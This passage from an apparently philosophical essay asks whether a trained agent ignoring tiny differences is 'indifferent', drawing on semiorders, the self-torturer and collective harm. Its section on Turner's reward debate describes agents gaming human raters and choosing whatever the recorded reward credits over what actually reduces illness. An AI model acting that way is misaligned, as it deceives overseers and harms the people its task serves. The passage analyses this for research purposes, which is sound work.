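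The agent's weak preference shifts in the right direction when A improves. If A and B were exactly equal, the agent would choose each half the time, and improving A by 0.01 would raise its share to 52.5 percent. If preferring A means choosing it more than half the time, the agent is indifferent when the options are equal and prefers A once it is slightly better. It passes the test by this standard, although an experimenter would need to observe about 1,500 choices to distinguish 52.5 percent from an even split with 97.5 percent reliability.

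This probabilistic definition of preference is common in research on choice, but it makes step 6 of the negative argument almost impossible to satisfy. Only an agent that chose A exactly half the time would be indifferent, and random changes during training almost never leave a policy at exactly that rate. The definition also counts the unchanged 30 percent as a preference for B, though nothing in training supported one. For practical purposes, it is more useful to know how much the choice rate changes with Δ.

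Pooling choices across many training runs can also be misleading. In the town at a learning rate of 0.1, each agent takes the same action nearly every time, but 39 percent of agents settle on B, so the pooled choices look like a moderate preference for A.

### Differences below a threshold

An agent could also ignore every difference smaller than some fixed size. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described this structure in 1956 and called it a semiorder. The agent prefers x to y only if

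v(x) − v(y) > t,

where v is the value of an option and t is the threshold, and it treats options closer than t as equal. Strict preference is still transitive, but indifference is not. With t at 0.01, the agent is indifferent between 5.000 and 5.008 days and between 5.008 and 5.016, but it prefers 5.016 to 5.000.

An agent that rounds values to the nearest hundredth also misses most small differences, but as a value rises in steps of 0.001, the agent notices the one step in ten that crosses a rounding boundary. Kagan and Nefsky disagree partly about which of these patterns describes the victim's pain. Kagan's argument requires that the victim notice some step. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, holds that no single step need be noticeable, because being indistinguishable is not transitive, and mentions semiorders as one way to formalize this. Hedden replies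 that being *exactly* as painful must be transitive even if seeming as painful is not. He accepts, however, that a series of options on a par can get worse overall without any option being worse than the one before it.

Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.01 days manages the town's health program, and contractors propose 1,000 changes, each of which would make the program prevent 0.001 fewer days of illness. If the agent compares each proposal only with the current program, it detects no difference and has no objection to any of them. After all 1,000 changes, the program prevents one day less of illness than it did originally, which is a hundred times the threshold. If the agent instead compares each proposal with the original program, the same threshold limits the total loss to 0.01 days, because the agent accepts ten changes and rejects the eleventh, which would bring the loss to 0.011.

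Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) has the same structure, with a payment at each step. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. He receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one setting, an increase too small to feel, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, but after a thousand steps he is in agony and would gladly return all the money to go back to zero. He needs to compare later settings with earlier ones and choose where to stop, because continuing will always seem better if he compares only neighboring settings.

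Memory doesn't help when 1,000 different agents make one change each. Each agent considers only its own loss of 0.001, and it can't learn what the others are about to do by comparing the program with its original state. *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, connects the self-torturer to this kind of case. Barnett lists them among the philosophers who argue that even a very small contribution always has some chance of making a relevant difference. Parfit would have the agents consider what they do together. This is easier for copies of one trained model, since they share a policy and tend to choose alike. A developer who compares a policy of accepting such changes with one of refusing them is comparing a loss of one day with no loss.

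If an objective sums over people, it also matters whether the agent applies the threshold before or after summing. On Barnett's staircase, an agent that ignored any change of one drop per person would count one large gain and no losses each time the travelers moved, so it would approve the move forever. If it added up the water first, it would find the total unchanged. An agent could therefore estimate every large loss accurately and still misjudge the sum because it discarded the small terms before adding.

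An agent with a threshold can still be sensitive to small gains on average. Suppose the agent takes B unless A is more than 0.01 days better, and A's advantage is spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 across the situations it meets. Improving A by 0.001 everywhere then changes the agent's choice in 1 percent of situations, those where A was just short of the threshold. Kagan's butcher example works the same way, except that the threshold comes from the crate instead of the agent's decision rule. If A's advantage were always between 0 and 0.005, the same improvement would change nothing, as in Budolfson's T-shirt example.

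Noisy training does not usually create a fixed threshold below which differences are ignored. An analyst might set one by reporting a tie unless the averages differed by more than 1.96 standard errors, which after 1,000 trials of each action would mean ignoring observed differences below 0.088 days. Policy-gradient training instead changes the policy after every update with a nonzero advantage, so a semiorder, which assumes a fixed threshold, is at best a rough model of the result.

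### Does the agent value what its training rewarded?

What the agent values also affects whether missing a difference amounts to indifference, and researchers disagree about how far rewards determine those values. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that policy-gradient training will probably not produce such agents. If a robot receives reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as those for recognizing trash and picking it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already helping to produce the behavior.

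One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing humans whose main goal is to reproduce as much as possible. He also points out that selection for reward equally favors anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally.

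Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favor reward-seeking over time. He thinks incomplete exploration would not plausibly teach an agent to value the task instead unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

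Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches may be enough, because an agent trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out which response the rater would score highest. Steven Byrnes answered that training might still favor a policy that earns slightly less reward, because regularization penalizes some policies more than others. Richard Ngo thought that agents might acquire other goals before training converged.

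This exchange depends on the same question as the choice between A and B. Suppose reasoning about the rater earns 0.01 more per task than honest work, and the reward noise is 1. Training could pick up this advantage even while it misses A's, because the strategy, like the word "goblin", can appear in almost any task. But regularization, such as a KL penalty, can limit how much the policy changes. With β at 0.1, a policy that began by reasoning about the rater 1 percent of the time would do so only 1.1 percent of the time at the optimum.

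Suppose developers reward an agent in training for the total days of illness avoided. If Turner is right, the agent could acquire any of several goals that earned similar rewards. One would be to reduce illness in general, and another might be to treat large outbreaks and ignore everything else. Only the general goal would lead the agent to want A. The two goals favor the same actions when the stakes are large but not when only 0.01 days are at stake, so the rewards might do little to determine which one the agent acquires. Its earlier training and how easy each goal is to learn would then matter more.

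If Christiano is right, the agent chooses whatever it expects to earn the most reward. Noise with a mean of zero doesn't change which option that is, so the agent will choose A for an advantage as small as its predictions can resolve. However, it is sensitive to recorded reward, not to illness. If the town's counting method credits B with an extra 0.02 days, an agent that knows this will choose B even if it also knows that A avoids more illness. If the developers merged the scores of A and B, the agent would be indifferent between them in the strict sense, since a slight increase in A's recorded reward would be enough to make it choose A.

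### Two answers

The best argument for answering yes is that the agent behaves as it would if the gain did not exist, so it makes sense to call it practically indifferent. Over a billion choices, an agent that takes A and B equally often leaves the town with 5 million more days of illness than one that always takes A. Whether the agent would have chosen A under other conditions makes no difference to the people who fall ill. If the agent has a separate score for each action and training left those scores equal, nothing in it ranks A above B. Calling it ignorant of the better option would suggest that it has a goal A would serve better, but this agent has only its two scores.

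The best argument for answering no is that an agent can value a small gain without being able to detect it. Suppose a doctor has treated a few hundred patients with two drugs and cannot tell which works better, though one cures two more patients in every thousand. She might prescribe either drug, but she is not indifferent to those two patients, and she would switch to the better drug if a large trial identified it. A trained agent could be in the same position. If it values reducing illness in general, whether it learned this from large differences, from text or from some other part of its training, then it fails to choose A because it lacks information. Telling it the two averages would change its choice.

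These answers differ on whether the agent has a goal that extends to differences smaller than its rewards could reveal. We can infer indifference from training's failure to resolve a difference only if the agent has no such goal. The earlier tests for calculation, which give the agent exact inputs and shrink the difference, could tell the two cases apart. An agent that kept choosing the larger total would have been missing information, whereas one whose choices stopped responding below some size would be practically indifferent to gains smaller than that. But an agent that only lacks information may still lose the town just as many days as an indifferent one until someone gives it the averages.
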